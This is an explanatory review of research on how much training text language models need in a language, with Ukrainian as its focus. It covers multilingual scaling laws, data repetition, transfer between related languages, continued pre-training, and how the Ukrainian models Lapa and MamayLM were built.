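| Very low | 25.4 | 16.0 | 9.4 |

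A single gap in chrF++ scores is hard to interpret because scores in different target languages are not on the same scale. The steady widening of the gap is better evidence, although languages with little text may also differ in ways that affect the metric, such as having longer words.

The Bible results may overstate how well models understand a rare language. Models have almost certainly read the English Bible many times, so a model that recognises a few names could recall the verse instead of translating it. Alastruey and colleagues also warn that their automatic metrics can't show whether a translation into a rare language is grammatical or natural. Models often answered in the wrong language, and better instructions might have improved the existing models' results.

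A model trained on plenty of Russian and Polish but hardly any Ukrainian might still sort Ukrainian tweets by emotion fairly well. It would be much less likely to write several paragraphs of correct Ukrainian without mixing in Russian or Polish forms. A model that can do this with no Ukrainian examples in its prompt was therefore very probably trained on a good deal of Ukrainian text.

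## How much text in a language is enough?

How much text a model needs in a language depends on the task, the size of the model, the quality of the text, how often the text is repeated in training, and what else the model is trained on. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.43 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated many times. They tested the models on easy science questions, machine-translated into Arabic, on which guessing would score about 25%. The best model trained only on Arabic scored 33.6%, while the best model trained on the same Arabic text plus English scored 41.4%.

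### A formula for loss

Most research on this question measures loss, because it needs only ordinary text and no test questions. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a scaling law for loss to 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_eff^β

- **L** is the loss on new text in the target language, adjusted so that different tokenisers give comparable results.
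- **N** is the number of parameters in the model.
- **D_eff** is the effective data, explained below.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word.
- **A** and **α** describe how loss falls as the model grows.
- **B** and **β** describe how loss falls as the effective data grows.

The paper's appendix gives fitted values for six languages, including Russian but not Ukrainian. For models trained only on Russian, with a tokeniser built for Russian, E is 0.82, A is e^10.07, B is e^13.28, and α and β are both 0.63. The appendix also gives a second set of values for models trained only on Russian but with a tokeniser shared by many languages. The table applies both sets to a 2-billion-parameter model.

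| Russian tokens, all different | Loss with Russian tokeniser | Loss with shared tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.10 | 1.62 |
| 10 billion | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| 100 billion | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Increasing the Russian text from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss far more than increasing it from 10 billion to 100 billion. Beyond 100 billion, even unlimited Russian text would lower the loss by less than 0.1.

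The two columns agree well at 100 billion tokens and badly at 1 billion. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared tokeniser makes training slightly less efficient, yet the fitted values give it a large advantage at 1 billion tokens, so the formula is probably unreliable for so little text. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) reports a similar limit for a different multilingual law, whose predictions are much more accurate above 25 billion tokens of training data than below. Such laws work worst for small languages, for which people would most like a forecast. For Swahili, with 770 million unique tokens, the fitted value of E is exactly zero, which probably reflects the shortage of data more than anything about Swahili.

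Effective data combines text in the target language with text in other languages:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_t is the number of training tokens in the target language. Dᵢ is the number in language *i*, one of a few languages with their own weight, and D_other is the number in all the other languages. The weight τ is the value of one token in another language relative to one in the target language. If τ were 0.05 for English (an invented figure), 100 billion tokens of English would count as 5 billion tokens of the target language. The function S discounts repeated text.

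Including other languages greatly improves the fit. When Longpre and colleagues counted only text in the target language, the law explained 70% of the variation in multilingual runs held out of the fitting. With the other languages included, it explained 98%, and 82% for mixes of languages unlike any used in the fitting.

### Repeating scarce text

Let U be the number of unique tokens a developer has in a language, and D the number the model reads, counting repeats. Up to the end of the first pass, every token counts in full, so S = D. After that,

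S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

The parameter λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Longpre and colleagues do not publish a fitted value for it, so this example uses an illustrative value of 0.5. If a model reads 10 billion unique tokens four times, D/U is 4, and the formula gives 10 × [1 + (1 − e^(−1.5))/0.5], so the 40 billion tokens read are worth about 25.5 billion new ones. Ten passes would be worth 29.8 billion, and no number of passes could be worth more than 30 billion. With the same λ, the nearly 3 billion tokens of Amharic that mT5 read from a corpus of 0.3 billion would be worth about 0.9 billion.

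Developers often use a simpler rule, that repetition is worthwhile for about four passes. The rule comes from experiments on English that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text when training Phi-4, an exception noted in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), which reviews this work. Some developers go a little past four with scarce languages. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) set a limit of six passes, and used about 4.5 for Estonian and only one for Swedish, which had more text.

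Four passes is roughly where the gains shrink, and harm can begin much later. In their experiments on 200 million tokens of Arabic alone, Jeha and colleagues recorded the pass at which each model reached its lowest loss:

| Model size (parameters) | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 69 |
| 380 million | 27 |
| 600 million | 21 |
| 1.43 billion | 7 |

Larger models memorise a small corpus sooner, and from then on their loss on new text rises. Repeated passes through the same corpus can therefore keep improving a small model dozens of times over, but may stop helping a large one after a few. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) also reports that larger models overfitted earlier when scarce German, French and Swahili text was part of a larger training mix, though their lowest loss was still below that of smaller models. The best number of passes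 depended mainly on the amount of unique text.

Repeating good text can also work better than training on more text of mixed quality. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models with 350 million parameters did better when trained 3.6 times on a selected 28 billion tokens of German than when trained once on 100 billion varied tokens. Ukrainian has tens of billions of tokens on the web, so a developer could discard a lot of poor text and repeat the rest, but there is much less to discard in a language with only a few million tokens.

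### The cost of adding languages

When a model learns more languages, they compete for its parameters, and loss in each language tends to rise. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on between 4 and 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each, and compared them with models trained on one or two. They fitted a second law, in which K is the number of languages:

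L = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D_t^β

They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that a model needs more parameters as languages are added, and the negative ψ means that it needs less text in each language, because learning one language helps it learn the others.

Suppose a developer wants to go from 10 languages to 40 without raising the loss in any of them. According to the law, the way to do this with the least computation is to make the model 1.4 times as large and train it on 2.74 times as many tokens in total. If the original model was trained on 10 billion tokens in each language, the new one would be trained on about 6.8 billion in each, or 32% less. Training would take 3.8 times as much computation, because computation depends on model size multiplied by total tokens.

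An exponent ψ of only −0.04 gives a saving of 32% because the required text changes by a factor of 4^(ψ/β), and the published result implies that β is only about 0.15 in this fit. With β this small, extra text lowers the loss slowly, so even a small benefit from other languages replaces a lot of text.

The result is hard to apply to Ukrainian in a typical model. The law assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores repetition, whereas Llama 2 had over a thousand times as much English as Ukrainian. It also predicts averages, which can hide worse results in individual languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and used their own scaling law to estimate the extra computing needed. With 1.92 times the computing, average loss in the original 50 languages returned to its earlier level, but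 32 of them were still worse off. Bringing all 50 back to their earlier levels took 2.32 times.

Dag and colleagues also found that adding languages hurts performance more in some model designs than in others. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so developers can add parameters without much more computing per token. The researchers compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, keeping the amount of text in each of the original 12 the same. The extra languages raised the loss by 0.080 on average in an ordinary model and by 0.014 in a model with 32 experts.

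In the largest models of the main experiment, which had about 590 million active parameters, the additional languages lowered the loss early in training and raised it later. This makes sense if other languages help most while a model has read little of the target language.

In *ÜberWeb* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI argues that much of the curse comes from poor text rather than a lack of parameters. In its experiments, which each paired English with one of 13 other languages, better English text improved results in 12 of the 13. But the experiments varied the quality of the text and not the number of languages, so they don't rule out that competition for parameters also matters.

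### Small models and small corpora

Before these laws, the largest comparison was *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), by Tyler Chang and colleagues, which covered about 250 languages. Many had very little text. Silesian, for instance, had 7.3 million tokens. The models were small, with at most 45 million parameters. Chang's team found that adding text in other languages can improve a model's performance in a language with little text of its own, especially if the languages are similar and the model has enough capacity for them. With very small corpora, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

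In *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), the same team then trained a separate small model for each of 350 languages. Each model had at most 125 million parameters, and its training text was equivalent to at most 200 million English tokens, repeated ten times. The team compared these models with four multilingual models of 4.5 to 10 billion parameters, including BLOOM. In 98 of 204 languages, the small models predicted new text better than all four.

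Some of the multilingual models did very badly. Chang and colleagues also built bigram models, which predict each token from only the one before it, and these beat BLOOM in 20 of the 46 languages compared.

This is weaker evidence against multilingual training than it seems, because the multilingual models were trained on hardly any text in many of these languages. BLOOM's training data contained 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language of Ghana with about 8 million native speakers. Another multilingual model concentrated on 30 fairly large languages, and the small models beat it in only two of them. Goldfish therefore shows mainly that making a model bigger can't make up for having almost no text in a language.

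The English Goldfish models also give a rough idea of how much text a model needs to write readable sentences. Given the words "Goldfish are" to continue, the model trained on about 1 million tokens kept repeating "of the most". The model trained on about 20 million produced a grammatical but strange sentence. The one trained on about 200 million wrote, "Goldfish are a species of fish that are found in the sea." That sentence is grammatical but false, since goldfish live in fresh water. One sentence per model is only an illustration, but the test scores show the same difference between grammar and knowledge.

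### Token counts and test scores

The Goldfish models averaged 78.8% across 74 languages on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing would score 50%. Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters averaged 78.0%. The Goldfish models scored 28.2% on reading comprehension, where guessing would score 25%, and 2 to 5 points above chance on two tests of common-sense reasoning. A few hundred million tokens can thus teach a small model a good deal of grammar without enabling it to answer questions about a passage.

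More text improves scores on questions about facts. When Jeha and colleagues increased the Arabic corpus from 200 million to 2 billion unique tokens, the best score on the science questions rose from 33.6% to about 42% for a 1.43-billion-parameter model trained only on Arabic. Adding English to the smaller corpus improved the score nearly as much.

DatologyAI's results extend to larger models. The company trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each. Of those tokens, 7.75% were in 13 languages other than English, an average of about 6 billion per language. The table compares the models' scores in Spanish with those of Meta's models of the same sizes. All three tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 25%.

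| Model | General knowledge | Science | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI, 3 billion parameters | 46% | 63% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 47% | 56% | 56% |
| DatologyAI, 8 billion | 55% | 73% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55% | 67% | 74% |

DatologyAI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.2 on about 100 billion tokens in each supported language. If so, careful selection and rewriting of text reduced the amount needed to about a sixteenth. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the estimate divides all of Meta's multilingual text among seven languages, but Meta also trained on others. Takase and Honda's samples, described earlier, suggest that Spanish made up only 0.2% to 0.3% of Llama 3.1's data, or roughly 30 to 45 billion tokens. DatologyAI also sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result.

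Even so, the comparison is good evidence that 6 billion well-chosen tokens can be enough for solid scores on these tests, at least in a language related to English and when the model is also trained on over 900 billion other tokens. Model size also had an effect, as the larger DatologyAI model scored 14 points higher on reading than the smaller one trained on the same text.

Text quality also affects the amount needed in other studies. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), models trained on English text machine-translated into Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish needed about 28 billion tokens to match the scores of models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text in those languages. But many multilingual tests are translated from English, so models trained on translated text may do unusually well on them. A test written by Danes about Denmark might give a different result.

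The next table lists the results that relate the amount of text in a language to a score. They come from different languages, tests and models, so they are examples and not thresholds.

| Ability | Text in the language | Model size | Text in other languages | Score (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence, 74 languages | about 1 to 200 million tokens | up to 125 million | none | 79% (50%) |
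| Easy science questions, Arabic | 200 million | 1.43 billion | none | 34% (25%) |
| Easy science questions, Arabic | 200 million | 1.43 billion | tens of billions | 41% (25%) |
| Easy science questions, Arabic | 2 billion | 1.43 billion | none | about 42% (25%) |
| General knowledge, Spanish | about 6 billion | 8 billion | over 900 billion | 55% (25%) |
| Reading comprehension, Spanish | about 6 billion | 8 billion | over 900 billion | 76% (25%) |

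Translation is missing because the amount of text alone does not predict how well a model translates. Shao and colleagues found that translation also depends heavily on whether the data include documents that mix two languages. Writing is missing because none of these studies measured how much text a model needs to write well.

The token counts in the table also come from different tokenisers, so the same count can represent quite different amounts of text. In *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), a tokeniser that treated languages more evenly fitted 20% to 48% more text into the same number of tokens.

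### Does lower loss mean a more useful model?

The scaling laws predict loss rather than the accuracy users care about, but the two are often closely related. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) compares several ways of predicting accuracy from loss in multilingual models. On every task except one, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the best predictor was e^(−loss), the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with it.

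Jeha and colleagues found where the relation breaks down. Within a single training run, loss was an excellent guide: the version of a model with the lowest loss in Arabic was nearly always close to the best on the science questions. Between models trained with and without English, it was misleading. They calculated how much more Arabic a model without English would need to match one with English:

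| Model size | To match its loss | To match its science score |
|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 600 million | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.43 billion | 3.2 times | 8.1 times |

For the largest model, looking only at loss would have greatly underestimated the value of English. Jeha and colleagues suggest that 200 million tokens of Arabic don't contain enough facts to answer the questions, while the English text does. The test may also favour English, because its questions were first written in it. After more tuning, their estimate based on the largest model's science score rose to 13.4 times as much Arabic, or 2.7 billion tokens, but this was extrapolated from a fitted line beyond the largest corpus they tested. In a direct comparison, the model with English scored slightly below one trained on 2 billion tokens of Arabic, so "nearly ten times" is a safer estimate.

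Loss can also improve with little gain in test scores. When Jeha and colleagues made the models trained only on Arabic almost ten times larger, loss fell steadily, but the science score rose only from 29.7% to 31.1%. In experiments by Foroutan and colleagues, loss got worse but test scores hardly moved. The 32% saving in the ATLAS law is for reaching the same loss, so the resulting model may not be equally good at answering questions, and nobody has tested whether it is.

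### Do results from small models apply to large ones?

Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people use every day, and small models fail many tests however much text they are trained on. *MoTo* (2026) reports that models of 1 billion parameters were close to chance on Belebele, a reading test, and INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tests on models of 1.46 billion parameters, each trained on a single language, and found only 84 that gave a useful signal early in training. The rest were too hard, too noisy or otherwise unsuitable. A score near chance from such a small model is weak evidence that the language had too little text, since DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model scored 62% in Spanish on the same kind of reading test as Belebele.

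Scaling laws also become less accurate outside the range of the experiments. Dag and colleagues fitted their law to models with up to 590 million active parameters. When they predicted the loss of models they had left out of the fitting, the typical error was 0.033. They then tested the law on a larger model trained for longer, with 1.15 billion active parameters and 21 billion in total, which is still many times smaller than leading models. The error was 0.173, about five times as large. Without the discount for repeated text it would have been 0.316, and the worst predictions were for languages whose text was repeated many times in training.

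It is easier to predict whether a larger model will need less text in the target language than how much less. If a model is trained on plenty of text in other languages, a larger one probably needs less text in the target language to reach a given score. The Arabic results and DatologyAI's two models both support this. If the model is trained only on a small corpus, making it larger helps little, and repeating the text stops helping sooner. The first case applies to leading models, since they are trained on trillions of tokens in English and other languages.

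Evidence from large models is scarce. Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and used DatologyAI's text, scored 77% on general knowledge in Spanish and 91% on reading. But it trained on 17 trillion tokens, and the same 7.75% share would give about 100 billion tokens per language. Its scores don't show how well a model of that size would do with 6 billion per language.

### Where Ukrainian falls

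Some developers need a practical rule despite these uncertainties. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) divides languages into four groups by how many words each has in FineWeb2 and recommends a different approach for each group. The examples of Amharic, Ukrainian, Polish and Russian use the word counts given earlier.

| Words in FineWeb2 | Recommended approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|
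| Up to 5 million | Translate requests into English and the answers back | Inuktitut |
| 5 million to 2 billion | Train an existing model further on the language | Amharic, Māori |
| 2 billion to 100 billion | Make small adjustments for particular tasks | Ukrainian, Polish |
| Over 100 billion | Use existing models | Russian |

Zamir and colleagues chose these limits as practical guides and did not derive them from experiments. The table shows how much text exists, not how much any particular model was trained on. Inuktitut speakers may need translation whichever model they choose, but whether a model was trained on enough Ukrainian text depends on its developer.

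A developer who includes Ukrainian on purpose can easily supply tens of billions of tokens. The training mix for *MrBERT* (2026), a family of models that analyse text rather than generate it, had 57 billion tokens of Ukrainian out of 6.1 trillion, or 0.9%. It had only 44 billion tokens of Polish, although the web holds about three times as much Polish as Ukrainian, so the developers' choices clearly affected how much of each language the mix contained.

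Models that don't list Ukrainian may still have been trained on a similar amount. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 was roughly 13 to 45 billion tokens, which is more than the 6 billion per language that gave good results in DatologyAI's models, although Meta's text was probably less carefully selected. Llama 2, with about 1.4 billion tokens of Ukrainian, is harder to judge. That is several times the amount from which small models learn basic grammar, but in the range where a model's knowledge may depend heavily on its English training text. Llama 2 could plausibly follow a Ukrainian question and answer it with facts learned from English text, but still make mistakes in its written Ukrainian.

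## Can other languages or later training make up for missing text?

When the web has too little text in a language, developers add text in related languages, add machine-written text, or start from an already trained model. How much these methods help depends on what the model has already learned, and some make it worse at other languages.

### How many tokens is another language worth?

Besides the scaling law described earlier, Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between pairs of languages. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of one language and recorded its loss. Then they trained a second model of the same size on equal parts of that language and another one, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

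score = (2 × tokens for the one-language model − tokens for the two-language model) / tokens for the one-language model

The factor of 2 is there because only half of the second model's text is in the target language. Suppose the target is Ukrainian and the other language is Russian. These are some possible results:

| Tokens the two-language model needs | Ukrainian tokens among them | Score |
|---|---|---|
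| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.50 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 |
| 93.7 billion | 46.8 billion | −0.23 |
| 100.4 billion | 50.2 billion | −0.39 |

In the first row, Russian text replaces a quarter of the Ukrainian text. In the second, it makes no difference, and in the last two, the model needs more Ukrainian than it would without Russian.

The last two scores are the published averages for language pairs that share a script (−0.23) and pairs that do not (−0.39). By the formula, the average two-language model needed about 12% more text in the target language if the scripts matched and 20% more if they differed. These conversions are rough, because the paper plots "normalized" scores without defining the normalisation.

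Sharing a language family also raised the scores. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script matters so much because languages with the same letters can share tokens.

### Why a negative average does not make other languages useless

A negative score means only that the competition for parameters described earlier hurt performance more than the second language helped it. Scores improved in larger models, which have more room for both languages, and pairs that had interfered with each other came closer to zero.

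The comparison also depends on the developer having plenty of text. When Jeha and colleagues had only 200 million tokens of Arabic, adding English helped as much as having several times as much Arabic. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that transfer scores are higher when models have trained on fewer tokens.

An average over all pairs also hides the useful ones. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, as did Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets. But Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language.

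One language can help another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11, or practically none, so a developer can't assume that Vietnamese helps Russian just because Russian helps Vietnamese. Closely related languages helped each other more evenly, and the paper names Russian and Ukrainian as a highly symmetric pair. But this symmetry is per token, and the web has far more Russian than Ukrainian, so any benefit in a typical web corpus would go mostly to Ukrainian.

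The Russian–Ukrainian score is also an estimate, because Longpre and colleagues measured transfer directly only among ten languages, which included Russian but not Ukrainian. They predicted the other scores from how a multilingual model's loss in each language changed after further training on another language. For pairs they had measured, predictions made this way explained 85% of the variation in scores, but the ten languages were all fairly large, so the method may be less accurate for smaller ones.

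### When a close relative gets in the way

A model can also carry over too much from a related language. The standard Ukrainian for "take part" is *брати участь*. Copying the Russian *принимать участие* word for word gives *приймати участь*, which Ukrainian style guides reject. Both words are Ukrainian, so a language classifier would label the phrase Ukrainian, and a reader who doesn't know the language well would find it fluent.

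Loss is a poor way to detect such errors. Many Ukrainians write *приймати участь* themselves, so a model that assigns the phrase a high probability may predict ordinary web text slightly better than one that follows the standard. For the same reason, finding the phrase in a model's output doesn't prove that it came from Russian training data. Researchers could test whether Russian data causes the errors by training the same model with and without it and asking Ukrainian editors to mark the errors in both models' output.

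In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) had editors mark errors, including phrasing borrowed from other languages, in Latvian and Estonian text written by language models. In Latvian, Tilde's model made fewer than one error per 100 words, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The paper doesn't count borrowed phrasing separately, and each model wrote only 2,000 to 4,000 words per language. Even so, the large differences show that a model can write understandable text in a smaller language and make far more mistakes than another model of similar size.

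### Starting from a finished model

A developer can continue pre-training a finished model on the target language instead of training a new one. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages, again using models with 2 billion parameters. The finished model had trained on about 420 languages, with English at 5% of the mix and most other large languages, including Ukrainian, at 1.4%.

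With continued pre-training, the finished model began with a much lower loss than the new one, but the new model reached a lower loss after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers don't know why the crossover varied so much.

The comparison leaves out the first model's training, since someone else has usually done it already. That model was trained on 1 billion tokens according to the paper's main text and 1 trillion according to the appendix. The appendix is almost certainly right, because a model trained on only 1 billion tokens could hardly stay ahead for another 144 billion. If so, the first model had already been trained on about 14 billion tokens of Ukrainian, and the experiment doesn't show how well continued pre-training works for a language that is new to the model.

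The crossover comes later for larger models. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for the computing needed to reach it:

C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65

C is the number of arithmetic operations and N is the number of parameters. (One figure in the paper gives a coefficient about nine times larger, but only the one used here agrees with the reported range.) Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so the crossover is at about 206 billion tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model and 660 billion for a 12-billion-parameter one. The 660 billion figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had about 8 billion parameters.

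The largest of the open corpora compared earlier has 81 billion tokens of Ukrainian. A developer training only on Ukrainian text would have to repeat all of it several times to reach the crossover, even for a fairly small model, so continued pre-training is the sensible choice.

Some of the gain from continued pre-training can come quickly, because the model only has to learn which language to answer in. *From English-Centric to Effective Bilingual* (2024) describes adding Ukrainian tokens to Mistral's vocabulary and training the model further. Before this training, about 35% of the tokens in its answers to Ukrainian prompts were English. After a few hundred steps, little or no English remained. That many steps would probably not be enough to learn a language from nothing, so Mistral must already have learned a good deal of Ukrainian.

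### Giving small languages a larger part of the mix

A developer who trains a new model can choose how often to use each language's text. Bergmanis and colleagues trained TildeOpen, which has 30 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages, plus code and mathematics. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.4 times, stopping once a language reached 26.1 billion tokens. This raised Latvian from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion tokens and Macedonian from 3.6 billion to 8.4 billion, still far below English's 397 billion. They didn't repeat Ukrainian text because it already had 26.6 billion tokens, just above the limit.

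They also changed the mix during training:

1. For the first 150 billion tokens, the languages had roughly equal parts.
2. For the next 1.35 trillion, the mix was closer to the amounts of text available.
3. For the last 500 billion, the parts were roughly equal again.

The first and last phases were meant to give every language a good start and finish, with the large languages' extra text used in between. The languages' shares of those two phases can't have been exactly equal, because an even split would have given each language about 19 billion tokens, more than twice what Macedonian had for the whole run.

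The table compares TildeOpen with three models of roughly similar size. The scores are averages over many European languages.

| | TildeOpen | EuroLLM | ALIA | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 22 billion | 40 billion | 27 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 4 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 99.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
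| Reading comprehension | 84.7% | 82.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| General knowledge, translated from English | 59.9% | 59.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% |
| National school exams | 66.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 71.2% |

TildeOpen had the least training text but did best on grammar and reading, while Gemma 2 was well ahead on knowledge. A balanced mix may teach a model more about how a language works, but it can't add facts that the text doesn't contain.

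It is hard to say how much of TildeOpen's success is due to the mix, because Bergmanis and colleagues report no version trained without the repetition or the changing mix. They also built a tokeniser that treats their main languages evenly, filtered the data heavily and included 71 billion tokens of translations. TildeOpen's perplexity per character was 13.8% better than Gemma 2's in the Baltic languages, but only 5.5% better in Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, such as Ukrainian.

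### Adding a language with a few hundred million tokens

For languages with much less text than Ukrainian, Zamir and colleagues tested their BYOL method on Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and Māori. They started from Google's Gemma 3, which already knew a little of both, and trained it on equal parts of three kinds of text:

- web pages in the language, which a large model had rewritten to remove errors and noise;
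- educational English web pages, machine-translated into the language;
- similar pages in English, to keep the model from losing its English.

The full mix had 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori, and the model was trained on it four times. Only about 144 million tokens of the Chichewa mix came from real Chichewa pages.

The researchers added the ingredients one at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over a dozen tests.

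| Text used for continued pre-training | Chichewa | English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| Chichewa web pages | 48.8 | 64.6 |
| The same pages, rewritten | 49.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewritten pages and English | 49.6 | 65.4 |
| Rewritten pages, English and translated text | 51.8 | 65.3 |

About three quarters of the gain came from ordinary Chichewa web pages. Machine-translated text added 2.2 points, though some of that may come just from training on more Chichewa text.

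The average probably overstates the improvement, because Zamir and colleagues machine-translated ten of the tests, which may favour a model trained on translated text. The score on one of these, a test of easy science questions, rose by 18 points. Scores on two tests translated by people rose less, by 4.5 points for general knowledge and 7.2 for reading comprehension.

The model's ability to write Chichewa improved much more. Its score for translating from English, measured on human-translated sentences, rose from 23.2 to 48.7 chrF++. The 12-billion-parameter model started higher and gained less, rising from 41.1 to 49.5.

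After further training on Chichewa instructions, the 4-billion-parameter model held up in English but got worse in many other languages. It also lost some of its safety training, with its score on ToxiGen, an English test about toxic language, falling from 81.5 to 42.5.

Zamir and colleagues repaired most of this damage without any more training, by merging models. Every model descended from the same Gemma base has the same set of parameters, so they can be added and subtracted one by one:

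merged = base + 0.4 × (Gemma's instruction-tuned model − base) + 0.6 × (Chichewa model − base)

The first bracket contains the changes from Google's later training, and the second contains the changes from the Chichewa training. The merged model recovered nearly all of its ability in other languages and scored 77.6 on ToxiGen. Its Chichewa average was 50.9, compared with 36.9 for Google's instruction-tuned model. The weights are a compromise, because giving the Chichewa model more weight eventually lowers the English score.

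For Inuktitut, which has too little text even for this method, the researchers built a separate translation system. They gave three OpenAI models general-knowledge questions, first in Inuktitut and then translated from Inuktitut into English. Translation raised the scores by 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points, but they stayed below the scores on the original English questions. The test was multiple-choice, so it didn't require translating answers back into Inuktitut, which a person using the model would need.

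### How Lapa and MamayLM were made

The developers of the two best-known Ukrainian models, Lapa and MamayLM, started with Google's Gemma models and used continued pre-training. A volunteer team from universities in Ukraine and Poland made Lapa, and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University in Bulgaria, made MamayLM.

| Model | Starting model | Tokens Google used | Tokens added | Added, as a share of Google's |
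|---|---|---|---|---|
| MamayLM v0.1 | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 8 trillion | 75 billion | 0.9% |
| MamayLM v1.0 | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12 trillion | 81 billion | 0.7% |
| Lapa v0.1 | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12 trillion | 35 billion | 0.3% |

Google's totals come from *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and the Gemma 3 total includes images. The figures for the two MamayLM versions come from INSAIT's *MamayLM Gemma 2 9B IT v0.1* and *MamayLM v1.0*, and include some English. Lapa's figure comes from dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*, an interview with the project's leader, Yuriy Paniv. Paniv also mentions 37 billion tokens, and puts Google's total at 6 trillion, half of what Google reports.

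The added text is small compared with Google's, but the starting model already knew Ukrainian. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) reports that the Gemma 3 base model scored 89.3% on a Ukrainian reading test where guessing would score 25%. These projects therefore show how to improve a model's Ukrainian, but not how much text it would take to teach Ukrainian to a model that didn't know any.

The Lapa team first changed the tokeniser, replacing 80,000 of Gemma's roughly 250,000 vocabulary entries with Ukrainian ones, according to Lapa LLM's *lapa v0.1.3 instruct*. A model can't use a new entry properly until training has given it suitable internal numbers. The team trained these numbers on about 240 million tokens of Ukrainian and kept those for the original entries fixed. Each token then covered about 49% more Ukrainian text, and the model generated text almost 50% faster. If the team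 counted its 35 billion tokens after this change, the same text would be about 52 billion tokens for the original Gemma 3.

Most of the team's work went into choosing the text. They scored it for readability, educational value, grammar and manipulation, and trained a classifier to remove propaganda. In the last stage they used high-quality material from Harvard Library. To teach the model to follow requests, they translated 1.5 billion tokens of instructions into Ukrainian. Paniv told dev.ua that the model still got its own name wrong, although the team thought they had included enough examples. Later training therefore doesn't reliably teach even a simple fact.

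Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* also includes the team's pre-training data, with 16.7 million higher-quality and 34.2 million lower-quality entries. Anyone can therefore check what the team added, but not the Ukrainian text that Google had used before.

For MamayLM v1.0, INSAIT took most of its text from Kobza, a large Ukrainian corpus that combines web pages and news. It gave extra weight to Ukrainian Wikipedia and added a small amount of English text so that the model would not forget English. INSAIT divided the data into two parts, trained a model on each and averaged their parameters. It then trained separate instruction-tuned models for Ukrainian and English and merged those too. A larger model wrote part of the instruction data, including questions and answers about Ukrainian history and culture, so any mistakes it made about Ukraine could have ended up in MamayLM.

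In 2026 INSAIT released MamayLM v2.0, again based on Gemma 3, in two sizes, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Its announcement doesn't give the amount of training text. At first the new version had trouble answering in Ukrainian, according to dev.ua's *The developers of MamayLM, an AI model for the Ukrainian language*, but the developers have since fixed the problem.

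## Which tests show that a model works in a language?

Working in a language takes several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. A multiple-choice test would probably have missed MamayLM v2.0's early trouble answering in Ukrainian, because a model can pass such a test by choosing letters.

### Seven abilities

| Ability | A suitable test | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
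| Replying in the right language | Request a story in Ukrainian and run language identification on it | Whether the story is grammatical or makes sense |
| Grammar | Have the model choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, and have an editor mark errors in its own writing | Whether it understands what it reads |
| Comprehension | Ask questions about a Ukrainian passage | Whether it can write Ukrainian |
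| Translation | Compare its translations in each direction with human ones | Whether it writes well without a text to follow |
| Local knowledge | Use exam questions written in Ukraine | Whether it learned the facts from Ukrainian text |
| Reasoning | Set maths problems in Ukrainian | Whether it could handle a text with less predictable wording |
| Free writing | Have native speakers rate letters and essays | Whether the facts in them are true |

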